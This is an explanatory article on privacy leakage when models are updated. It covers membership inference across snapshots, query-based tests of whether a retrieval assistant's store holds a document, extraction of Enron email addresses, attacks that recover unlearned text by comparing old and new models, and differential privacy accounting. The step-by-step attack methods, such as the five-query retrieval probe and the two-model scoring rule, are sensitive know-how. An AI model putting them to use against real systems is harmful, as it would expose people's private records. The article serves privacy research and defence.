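In one example from the paper, a record is a member of snapshots 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, and the attacker guesses 1 to 2 and 5 to 8. Five of the six guessed snapshots are correct, and they cover five of the seven true ones, so the F1 score is 77%. A separate score measures how well the guessed periods overlap with the true ones and penalises an attacker who splits one long period into many short ones.

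The table compares the attack with two simpler ones. The ranges cover three models and three datasets of each type.

| Models and measure | Fu and colleagues' attack | Judging each snapshot alone | Comparing neighbouring snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, snapshots | 84–91% | 65–82% | 39–61% |
| Language models, periods | 69–84% | 43–57% | 42–56% |
| Image classifiers, snapshots | 71–80% | 57–75% | 43–67% |
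| Image classifiers, periods | 64–71% | 27–47% | 30–49% |

Comparing neighbouring snapshots works badly here because the model's confidence on a removed record can jump as much between ordinary updates as it does when the record is added or deleted. Fu and colleagues also attacked Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters over 40 updates, and scored 84% to 95% on snapshots. They used perplexity instead of confidence. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and calculating it requires the probability the model gives each word.

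These scores are harder to interpret than accuracy because an F1 score has no fixed chance level. In one of the Llama tests, the attack that analyzed each snapshot separately scored 74%, but its 99.98% recall and 59% precision suggest it was probably labeling almost every record a member.

The experiments also favoured the attacker in other ways. About 99% of the test records entered or left the training data at some point, and the rest were members throughout. Because none was excluded throughout, the results don't show how often the attack would wrongly assign dates to someone whose data the company never used. Some of the models were also badly overfitted. The one with the highest snapshot score got 99% of its training examples right but only 43% of new ones. The default removal method was to train the model on deliberately wrong labels for the removed records, which probably leaves a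 clearer trace than retraining without them.

The attacker also needs many snapshots. In a test on one language model, the snapshot score fell from 90% to 73% when the attacker had a random half of the snapshots, and to 48% with a quarter. Fu and colleagues argue that access to several versions is realistic because companies such as OpenAI offer dated versions of their models. But a provider is unlikely to keep 80 versions available, and commercial versions may differ by much more than a small batch of records.

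### Systems that return only text

Most of these attacks need probabilities, which many chatbots and assistants don't provide, but hiding them doesn't always prevent an attack. When Fu and colleagues' language model returned only its chosen category, the attacker recorded whether each answer was right, and the snapshot score fell only from 91% to 88%. This is consistent with the proof that an attacker who sees only verdicts gains nothing from an old version, because the proof covers a single pair of versions and this attack used a long sequence.

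The result also depends on overfitting. The model got 99% of its training examples right but only 43% of new ones, so simply guessing "member" whenever its answer is right would be about 78% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. A model that does nearly as well on new examples would reveal much less this way.

An attacker could estimate probabilities for a system that writes free text by asking it the same question many times. If an update raises the chance that a reply mentions a certain fact from 30% to 32%, detecting the change reliably would take about 8,400 replies from each version. A change from 10% to 60% would show up in a few dozen replies. The attack is therefore most practical for records that change the model's answers a lot.

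Partial access to probabilities falls in between. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues limited the updated model's output to its few most likely next words, the phrases they found were less specific to the new messages. The attacker still had full access to the old model, though.

### Finding out whether a document is in a retrieval store

Retrieval systems are easier to attack through text alone, because the model receives the relevant document as part of its input. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers tend to be more accurate and more consistent when the store contains the document being asked about. An attacker can use this difference to test whether the store contains a particular document, without seeing any probabilities.

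*DCMI* (2025) considers attackers with different levels of access. Some have a sample of perhaps 1,000 documents from the store. The most restricted have only the document they want to test, and can't see the retrieved text or the model's probabilities.

In early attacks, the attacker asked the system directly whether a passage appeared in its context, or told it to fill in missing words from a document. Such requests are easy to recognise. In a later method, the attacker asked roughly 30 natural-sounding yes-or-no questions per document and needed another language model to work out the expected answers.

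Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, get more information from each question. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a confidential contract and wants to know whether a company's assistant can search it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker uses the contract to write five open questions, such as "What happens if the supplier delivers late?"
2. The attacker sends them to the assistant, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if its documents don't contain the answer.
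3. Software splits each reply into separate claims, and a language model checks whether the contract supports each one. A reply that gives a 2% weekly penalty with a 10% cap contains two claims to check.
4. The attacker combines the results into a score, which goes up with each supported claim and down with each "I don't know".

Checking whether the source supports a reply works better than measuring how similar they are, because a general reply about late deliveries may look a lot like the contract even when the terms don't match.

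On three public collections of medical and scientific documents, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991 with five questions per document, compared with up to 0.915 for the yes-or-no method with the same number. The attack's AUC stayed at around 0.90 with one model when Nguyen and colleagues added several common defences. When they asked GPT-4 to spot the attacker's questions, it caught only about 6%.

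The attacker must already have the document, so the attack only confirms that it is in the store. That can still be harmful if, for example, the document is a patient's record and the store belongs to a specialist clinic. A high score can be misleading. If the store holds an earlier draft with the same terms, the replies will match the contract even though the final version isn't there. A public document may also score high because it was in the model's training data.

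Comparing the system's answers before and after a document update would help the attacker with the second problem, because the model's own knowledge stays the same. If the assistant said "I don't know" on Monday and gave the contract's exact terms on Tuesday, a document containing those terms was probably added to the store. The attacker would need to ask each question several times on both days, because replies can vary even when the documents stay the same.

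## How adding or deleting some records exposes others

An update can also change how much a model reveals about people whose records it leaves alone. If the customer support company deletes one customer's conversations and retrains its model, another customer's email address may become easier to extract. (Extraction means getting a model to output a piece of its training data.)

### Why one record's leakage depends on the others

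Membership inference works when a model behaves differently with a record than without it, and the size of that difference depends on what else is in the data. Suppose a model estimates the price of a house by averaging the sale prices of similar houses in its training data. One house sold for 500,000, and nine similar ones sold for 300,000 each. The model's estimate for the first house is 320,000 with its record and 300,000 without it. If eight of the other owners have their records deleted, the first estimate rises to 400,000 and the second stays at 300,000. The gap is now five times as large, although the first house's record has not changed.

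Something similar happens in neural networks, though they don't average records this directly. According to *TRAP* (2026), a model first learns what its training examples have in common and then, if training continues, fits what is specific to each. Deleting examples similar to a record leaves that record with less in common with the rest, so the model probably has to fit more of it individually.

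Adding similar records can raise the risk that a record is extracted, even if it makes membership harder to infer. For example, an address such as john.smith@enron.com consists of parts that also occur in other people's addresses, and adding text that contains those parts can make a model more likely to output the whole address.

### Later training can expose an earlier address

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied this with email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They inserted each address once into Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on these articles. They had checked that the original model didn't already produce the addresses. To test for extraction, they gave the fine-tuned model 25,000 short prompts taken at random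 from web pages and searched its outputs for addresses from the training data. They ran the experiments five times with fresh randomness and repeated some with other text and other models, including Llama 3 8B.

Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every 10% of training. Some addresses that couldn't be extracted soon after the model trained on them became extractable later, when it trained on other text. They call this assisted memorization. Late in training, it was about three times as common as immediate memorization, in which an address is extractable at the first test after the model sees it.

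To test whether some addresses simply take time to become extractable, the researchers took four and repeated the relevant stretch of training seven times for each, using different text. The addresses became extractable in only 36% of these trials, so the particular text mattered. For 177 cases of assisted memorization, they then removed the text that overlapped with the names in each address and trained again. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable.

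The overlapping text may not account for all 167 prevented cases. In the earlier trials, the addresses stayed hidden 64% of the time when the model simply trained on different text. This comparison is rough, since it covers only four addresses, but it suggests that other changes to the text would also have prevented many cases. A simple classifier that counted shared names, domains and short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) provides further evidence for overlap. Among addresses with the same first name, it predicted which ones would surface, with 94% precision and 87% recall.

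In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could restore a model's ability to recall old addresses. They trained models on pairs of names and Enron addresses, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. They then had each model guess addresses for a list of names and fine-tuned it on 50 of its most confident guesses. With GPT-2 Medium, the number of target addresses recovered rose from 42 to 63 out of 100. The number still reached 57 when the list contained nobody from the original data.

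The same fine-tuning had no effect on a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. That model produced 13 of them before and after fine-tuning, presumably because some work addresses are easy to guess from a name. The gain therefore depended on what the first model had learned earlier. It was much smaller when the researchers paired names and answers at random, and almost disappeared when they explicitly made the model unlearn the addresses before fine-tuning.

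### Adding addresses

Companies may also retrain from scratch when more people agree to share their data. Borkar and colleagues simulated this by training ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on those plus another 10%, and so on. They generated text with top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the 40 most probable, weighted by probability. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. If each address had stayed equally easy to extract, doubling the number of addresses in the training data would have yielded only 114.

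The older addresses also became easier to extract. In 41 of 45 pairs of models, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of those in the smaller training set than the other model did. The number revealed from the first 10% of addresses rose more than sevenfold once the model had been trained on the full set. The pairs involve only ten models, so they are not 45 independent tests, but the direction is consistent.

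### Deleting addresses

For the deletion experiment, the researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. They extracted every address they could, deleted those addresses from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. After the first deletion, the model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others it had not produced before. The prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds, and other prompts or top-k sampling might still have found some. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

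Borkar and colleagues also trained five control models on the original, unchanged data. For both kinds of deletion, the models retrained after the deletion revealed more unique addresses than the controls in all five comparisons. Five controls are few, because a single retrained model would reveal more addresses than all of them by chance one time in six.

The newly exposed addresses were probably close to being extractable from the start, because they were already easier for the original model to predict than addresses that were never extracted. This helps explain which addresses were exposed, but not why a deletion exposed them. The reason may be that greedy decoding gives only one reply to each prompt, so when the most probable address is gone, the next most probable can take its place.

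The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and email addresses were the only type of personal data. Assisted memorization was less prominent in the smaller GPT-2 models, which suggests that it could matter more in much larger models, but these experiments don't show that. Overlap may also matter less for card numbers, which have much less in common than email addresses with shared names and domains.

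### The privacy onion effect

Research on image classifiers had already found that deleting some records can expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues used LiRA and 200,000 trained models to measure how easily an attacker could tell whether each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 had been used to train a model. They deleted the 5,000 most exposed photographs, retrained, and attacked again. The table shows the share of training-set members the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

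| Photographs tested | Members found |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the deletion | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 that stayed, before the deletion | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 that stayed, after the deletion | 0.6% |

The deletion reduced the overall rate from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the rate for the remaining photographs rose sixfold. The effect is named for the way removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another.

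A few similar photographs can be enough to hide an unusual one from the attack. When the researchers removed ten carefully chosen photographs from the training data, the attack's accuracy on one image rose from 66% to 81%. They compare this to a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. If engineers delete those examples and retrain, the boundary depends on the next closest ones.

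Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores for each photograph, so noise was not the cause. Nor was the smaller dataset, because deleting 5,000 random photographs barely changed the attack's success. Adding 5,000 mislabelled images from another collection didn't protect the remaining photographs, which counts against the idea that the deletion had freed up room in the model to memorise them.

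Random deletion did expose new email addresses in the language-model study. The results may differ because of how they were measured: extraction can depend on a few addresses crossing a threshold, while a small change in a few photographs would barely affect an average over thousands.

An attacker who can request the deletion of several records could also exploit this effect by choosing the ones that hide a particular person's record.

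### Exact and approximate unlearning

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, give a standard definition of unlearning. It is exact if it produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining without the deleted records. It is approximate if the two distributions are only close. For every set B of possible models, closeness means that

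P(unlearned model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in B) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Exact unlearning has ε = δ = 0.

Retraining from scratch without the deleted records removes their influence exactly. SISA, another exact method, uses less computation. It splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. Engineers then retrain only the models whose parts contained a deleted record. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, for example by training it to do worse on the deleted records.

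Many approximate unlearning methods have no proven values of ε and δ, so researchers test them with attacks. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual attacks, which apply one rule to every record, are much weaker than attacks tailored to each record, and so make these methods look safer than they are. Under two of the methods, leakage also increased for more than half of the records that were not deleted. That figure alone is weak evidence that unlearning exposes those records, because random variation would raise measured leakage for about half of them even if unlearning had no effect.

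### Recovering deleted text from two versions

Even exact unlearning protects a record only from attackers who don't have the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a dataset, then started again from the original model and fine-tuned it without 10% of the data. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and completes it one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest score:

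score = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give a word, and w controls how much weight the difference gets. Suppose the next word in a patient's record is "penicillin". The old model gives it a probability of 0.30 and the new one 0.10, while both give "aspirin" 0.40. An attacker with only the old model would choose aspirin. With w = 2, the score ranks words by p_old²/p_new, which is 0.90 for penicillin and 0.40 for aspirin, so an attacker with both models correctly chooses penicillin.

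The table shows how often the attacker completed a deleted passage exactly.

| Test | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Artificial medical records | 0% | 14% | 21% |

The retrained model alone revealed almost nothing. But an attacker who had kept the old Phi-1.5 model succeeded more than twice as often once the retrained one was released. Adding unrelated training data, up to ten times as much as the researchers had deleted, reduced the attack's success only slightly.

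In these tests the attacker needed part of each passage. The attack in *TRACE* (2026) works against approximate unlearning without any of the deleted text, but it requires all the parameters of both the old and new models. It first finds the tokens whose stored vectors changed, which narrows down the words in the deleted text. It then builds sentences from those tokens, favouring ones that are fluent under the old model and much less probable under the new one. On Llama 2 7B, it reconstructed 90% to 96% of the deleted samples exactly, depending on the dataset and unlearning method. Full retraining would probably make the first step much less useful, because it can change the vectors of nearly all tokens.

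### Identifying the records that stayed

Having a model's versions from before and after a deletion can also help an attacker identify the records that were kept. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, deleted 5% of an image classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. They then tried to tell the retained images from images neither version had trained on. With a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the attack was 94% accurate using both versions, 84% using only the old one and 86% using only the new one.

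The attack works because retraining leaves a model's confidence high on images it has memorised but changes its confidence on unfamiliar ones. Approximate methods made the attack less accurate, probably because they also change the model's confidence on retained images.

The deletion may not account for the attacker's whole gain. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds also tend to agree on memorised images and differ on unfamiliar ones, so an attacker might benefit from any second version, whatever the update changed. Testers could check this by running the same attack on a pair of models with no deletion between them.

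Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, classify records as deleted, retained or never used. Their attack uses the probability that each version of the model gives to the correct label. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

| Record | Old version | New version | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.53 |
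| Retained | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Never used | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 1.09 |

The difference identifies the deleted record, and the sum distinguishes the other two. After exact retraining, the attack's overall F1 score was between 59% and 93% on three image datasets, compared with about 33% for random guessing. On a language model with 70 million parameters, the attack scored 74% for short reviews and 64% for news documents.

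Those results depend heavily on overfitting. The language model got 99% of its training reviews right but only 46% of new ones. When neither version of a CIFAR-10 classifier was badly overfitted, the attack scored 38%, barely better than guessing.

Fu and colleagues also ran an older attack on each version separately. It correctly flagged 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as members before the deletion and more than 90% afterwards. Its guesses may not have become more reliable, though, since it may also have flagged more non-members.

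### Testing more than the deleted records

Deletion still helps against an attacker who has only the current model. In the news test, retraining Phi-1.5 cut such an attacker's exact recovery of the deleted text from 10.1% to 0.4%. The remaining risk to those records comes largely from old versions, so a company that honours a deletion request should also restrict or destroy the copies it keeps for rollback, though it can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

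Testing only the deleted records can miss leaks that the deletion caused in other records. Suppose a company deletes 20 customers' support conversations, retrains its model and finds that it can't extract any of their addresses. The model would pass this test even if it had started to reveal the address of a customer whose conversations were kept. To detect this, testers have to run the same extraction prompts and membership tests on retained records before and after the deletion, then compare any change in the results with the change from retraining on unchanged data. They also need to test records from earlier stages of training, because later fine-tuning can expose those too. A retained record that seems safe with one dataset may be exposed by the next batch of deletions, so testers need to repeat the tests after each batch.

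## What differential privacy guarantees when data changes

Differential privacy limits what a training procedure can reveal about any record, whatever attack someone uses. The guarantee covers only the addition or removal of one record. Extraction prompts and membership tests, by contrast, find only the leaks that testers look for.

### A limit on the effect of one record

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ by one record and every set E of possible outputs,

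P(M(S) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) is in E) + δ

Differential privacy and approximate unlearning use the same inequality, but differential privacy requires it to hold for every record, not just the deleted ones. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. Smaller ε and δ mean more privacy.

Suppose 10% of the models trained without a certain customer's message would answer yes to some question. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, that share must stay between 9% and 11% when the message is added. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, it can be anywhere from 3.7% to 27%.

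The δ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. Engineers typically set it below 1/n for a dataset of n records, according to *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020). A larger value could be dangerous, because a procedure that published one random record word for word would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

The definition therefore guarantees stability in the probabilities of answers rather than in individual answers. Two private training runs on identical data add different random noise, so their answers may still differ on many questions. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of a yes by at most 5 percentage points, so it adds at most 0.05², or 0.25 percentage points, to this churn on a yes-or-no question.

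### How well an attacker can guess

Suppose an attacker thinks a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, then sees the model. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(model | member) / P(model | non-member)

Suppose a record is equally likely to be in the data or not, so the odds that it is a member are 1 to 1 before an attacker sees the output. If δ is 0, differential privacy ensures that any output is at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. The odds after seeing the output are therefore at most e^ε to 1, so a guess of "member" is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The attacker's true-positive rate is also at most e^ε times the false-positive rate.

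| ε | Highest possible accuracy at equal odds | Most members an attack can find at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 98% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Humphries and colleagues prove that, for δ above 0, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). Setting δ to 0 in this bound gives the same accuracy limit.

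These are limits that an actual attack may not reach, and they depend on the odds of membership before the attack. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, a guess of "member" at ε = 1 is right at most 2.7% of the time.

### Clipping and noise

The company that publishes its average salary every month could protect a new employee by adding random noise to the average. Suppose it has 1,000 employees and counts any salary above 200,000 as 200,000, so one person can change the average by at most 200. If the noise has a standard deviation of 200, the published figure is typically off by about 0.4% for an average salary of 50,000. But an attacker who subtracts March's total from April's to find the new employee's salary would typically be off by about 283,000, making the estimate useless.

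Training a neural network privately works in a similar way. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats these steps:

1. Software picks a random batch of training records.
2. For each record, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on that record.
3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This step is called clipping, and it stops an unusual record from having an outsized effect.
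4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total.
5. It divides by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.

The noise in the total doesn't depend on the number of records in the batch, so a batch ten times as large has a tenth as much noise in its average. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used batches of about 518,000 text sequences to train VaultGemma, a Google language model with 1 billion parameters. The guarantee was ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

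In a test that gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it completed none of them from memory, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. The private model answered only 11% of quiz questions correctly, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 probably comes from that model's newer training method rather than from privacy.

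### What repeated updates cost

Attackers can query a private model as often as they like without weakening the guarantee, because the answers depend on the training records only through the model. Training on the same record again weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up under basic composition. A record used in twelve monthly updates at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 12.

A record used in only one update stays at ε = 1, even if an attacker compares all twelve versions. The earlier versions never used it, and the later ones depend on it only through a model that was already private. This holds only if the company leaves the record out of later training. *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024) points out that several earlier methods keep a store of old records to stop the model from forgetting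 them. Each update that uses a stored record raises that record's total ε.

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automates this accounting. The system divides incoming data into blocks, such as one per day, and adds a model's ε only to the blocks used to train it. When a block's total reaches a set ceiling, the system stops training on it. New blocks start at zero, so training can continue indefinitely if data arrives fast enough. But if each block is a day, the guarantee covers a single message rather than a person. A customer who writes once a month, and whose messages each go into one update at ε = 1, has a total of 12 after a year.

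Basic composition also overstates the risk. It adds twelve updates at ε = 1 to a total of ε = 12, which allows an attacker to be right more than 99.999% of the time. But at worst, each update gives the attacker a hint that is right 73% of the time, and a majority vote of twelve such hints (with a coin toss to settle ties) is right about 95% of the time.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) introduced a definition that tracks this more accurately. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling whether a record was used is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. If the two curves are equally likely, the best guess is right 69% of the time when μ is 1 and 93% of the time when μ is 3. Dong and colleagues describe a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private,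 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

Over several updates, the total is

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²)

In the salary example, μ is 1 for each month. An attacker who knows everyone else's salary can estimate the remaining one from a single month's average with a typical error of 200,000. If that salary stays the same for a year, averaging the twelve monthly estimates cuts the error to about 58,000, because the noise partly cancels out. The error falls by a factor of √12, so the total μ is about 3.5. This is much lower than the 12 that simple addition would give, but it still provides almost no privacy.

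### Why this is not robustness to a changed source

When a company changes its return policy, thousands of new records may differ from the old ones. If one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, k records can multiply it by up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, adding 100 records allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee puts practically no limit on how much the outputs can change.

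Under Gaussian differential privacy, a guarantee of μ for one record becomes kμ for k records. Twelve records in one update therefore multiply μ by 12, because their effects add up behind the same noise. One record in twelve updates multiplies μ by only √12, because each update has fresh noise.

A model's outputs must be able to change substantially when all its training records change, or the model could never learn anything new, such as the new return policy. Differential privacy also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. An assistant that ignores its training records and always tells customers they have 14 days to return an item has perfect privacy (ε = 0) but is wrong about the new policy.

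Duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way. VaultGemma's training mix could include a document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues note that their guarantee covers each copy of a repeated sequence separately. For a sequence that appears seven times, the basic limit rises from ε = 2 to ε = 14.

A group of records can also reveal something that no single record does. If a model's training patients all come from one hospital, an attacker may learn to recognise that hospital's patients and guess that they are members of the training set. Removing one patient's record would barely affect the guess, so differential privacy doesn't prevent it. Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split data into members and non-members so that similar records stayed together, and found that attacks could then identify members perfectly, even after differentially private training.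 They stress that this isn't a flaw in differential privacy, which isn't designed to hide what a group has in common.

A change in the data can also leak through parts of the system that the guarantee doesn't cover. Tobaben and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier with the labels "Healthy" and "Type 1". An update adds one patient with a new label, "Type 2". Even if training is private, an attacker who knows about this patient can see the new label in the classifier's list of possible answers and infer that the record was used. Engineers can avoid this by taking the labels from a large public list or by using part of the privacy budget to choose them. Private fine-tuning protects only the records used for fine-tuning, not the original model's training text or the documents that a retrieval system searches.

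### How close attacks come to the limit

Jagielski and colleagues tested the guarantee by attacking a classifier of clothing pictures after private updates with 100 new pictures. They reversed the guessing limit to get a minimum value of ε from the results. If an attack's guesses of "member" are right with probability p, ε must be at least ln[p/(1 − p)]. If 60% of those guesses are right, for example, ε is at least 0.41. To allow for luck, they used a cautious estimate of p from 400 trials at each setting.

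The proven values of ε ranged from 0.12 to 1.09. When the updates used only the new pictures, several of these values were 2.0 to 3.6 times the minimum shown by the attacks, compared with 5 to 10 times in earlier tests of single models. The theoretical limit is therefore close to what real attacks can achieve on updates, and engineers can't safely assume that a weak guarantee will protect data much better in practice than in theory.

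When the classifier was retrained on the old and new pictures together, the attacks couldn't show that ε was above zero. Jagielski and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence of safety. Full retraining also reuses every old record, so each record's total ε rises with every update, whereas training only on new records counts each record once.

Fu and colleagues tested two defences against their attack, which infers when records entered and left a model's training data. The defences were dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during both training and use, and differential privacy, with ε added up over all the updates. The table shows the attack's F1 score for individual snapshots and the model's accuracy on new examples.

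| Defence | Attack score, film reviews | Model accuracy, film reviews | Attack score, photographs | Model accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 43% | 78% | 72% |
| Dropout, 30% | 75% | 40% | 74% | 71% |
| Dropout, 50% | 58% | 41% | 61% | 72% |
| Differential privacy, total ε = 30 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| Differential privacy, total ε = 10 | 17% | 38% | 26% | 41% |

Differential privacy reduced the attack's score the most, but it also lowered the photograph classifier's accuracy by 20 to 31 points. The film-review model lost only 3 to 5 points, though it wasn't very accurate to begin with. Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best compromise, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

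The lowest attack scores probably overstate the protection. With a total ε of 10 on the film reviews, the attack found only 10% of the snapshots that a record belonged to, but 63% of the snapshots it named were correct. An attacker who labelled every record a member of every snapshot would probably have had a higher F1 score. In theory, a total ε of 10 still allows almost perfect guessing, so other attacks might succeed where this one failed.

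### Can a model adapt without leaking more?

A model must change in response to new records to adapt to a shift, and attackers look for traces of that change. The earlier update experiments give some support for a trade-off between adaptation and privacy, since increasing one of the hard shifts made new records easier to identify.

In *Privacy Drift*, Ahamed, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on four differently composed sets of photographs, one after another. They tried eight orders and attacked the model after each stage. The attack's AUC rose and fell with the model's accuracy on its training data, even when accuracy on the test data moved differently. This suggests that leakage depends more on how closely a model fits its training records than on how well it handles new cases. If so, a model could adapt better without leaking more, provided that it didn't overfit.

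Jagielski and colleagues note that larger updates can improve accuracy more and be harder to attack. With private training, their clothing classifier's accuracy stayed at around 75%, close to that of the non-private model, when ε was 0.2 or higher, but fell below 65% when ε was 0.06.

Differential privacy may reduce accuracy in ways that appear only after later updates. In *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model on 20 tasks in a row, each with new categories. With ε = 3, the model learned new tasks about as well as it did without privacy. But after 15 more tasks, its accuracy on the early ones was 44.2%, compared with 51.2% for the non-private version. A company that tested only on the newest data would miss this loss. The researchers reduced the forgetting by restricting which parts of the model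 each update could change. They chose those parts using only public weights and earlier private updates.

Privacy also interferes less with adaptation when more records show the change. If 400 of a month's 5,000 conversations mention the new 30-day return period, they push the model in the same direction, and the noise needed to hide any one of them may not hide the pattern. A billing fault that affects three customers is much harder to learn privately, because the model has to respond strongly to a few records.

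The company could wait until more customers report the fault, but the assistant would keep giving wrong answers in the meantime. The system built by Lécuyer and colleagues can retrain a model with more data or a larger ε until it reaches a target accuracy. But after a policy change, adding older data could make the model worse, because those records reflect the old rule. It would be simpler to put the new return rule in the assistant's document store, which doesn't require training on any customer's records.

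## Why data shifts can invalidate privacy tests, and which designs avoid this

Suppose the support company wants to know whether its retrained assistant reveals which conversations were in the latest update. The members in its test are this month's conversations, and the non-members are conversations from last year that the assistant never trained on. The new conversations mention a 30-day return period and the old ones mention 14 days, so a test could separate the two groups by that number alone, even if the assistant leaked nothing.

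Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*. A program that gives the same output whatever its training data can't leak anything. But if the known members are books from before 2020 and the known non-members are books from after 2023, a tester can guess membership from the books' vocabulary and topics. The guesses will be right more often than chance, so the tester will wrongly conclude that the program leaks.

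### Blind baselines

Testers can check for this problem with a blind baseline, a classifier that separates members from non-members without access to the model. It works like the domain classifiers that detect data shifts by separating old inputs from new ones. If the blind baseline does better than chance, the members and non-members aren't comparable.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests this on eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate attacks on large models. The blind method beat the best published attack on all eight, although sometimes only slightly. The table shows six of the datasets.

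| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and after 2023 | Members found at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Excerpts from older books and from books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Scientific papers from before March 2023 and from March 2023 | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
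| Scientific papers from February 2023 and from March 2023 | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions from two related collections | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The methods were simple. On the Wikipedia pages, guessing "member" if the latest date in a passage was before 2023 found 52% of the members, which beat the best attack. A classifier that counted words found 95%. For the papers in the third row, Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later.

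Collecting the two groups closer together in time makes them more alike but not identical. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and papers from that month were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a certain conference's formatting code. Matching the groups on average isn't always enough. The builders of the caption dataset had filtered it until members and non-members were hard to tell apart overall, but unusual characters still identified some members.

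These results show that an attack could have got the same score without detecting any membership. The published attacks may still have detected some, but these datasets can't be used to tell whether they did.

### Matching members and non-members

*OLMo-Detect*, the October 2026 benchmark for the OLMo 2 language models, is designed to remove such differences. Shi and colleagues started with texts that came from the same sources as the training data but weren't in it. They discarded any text if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data, because a near-copy of a training text is a poor example of a non-member. The remaining texts had an average overlap of about 5%.

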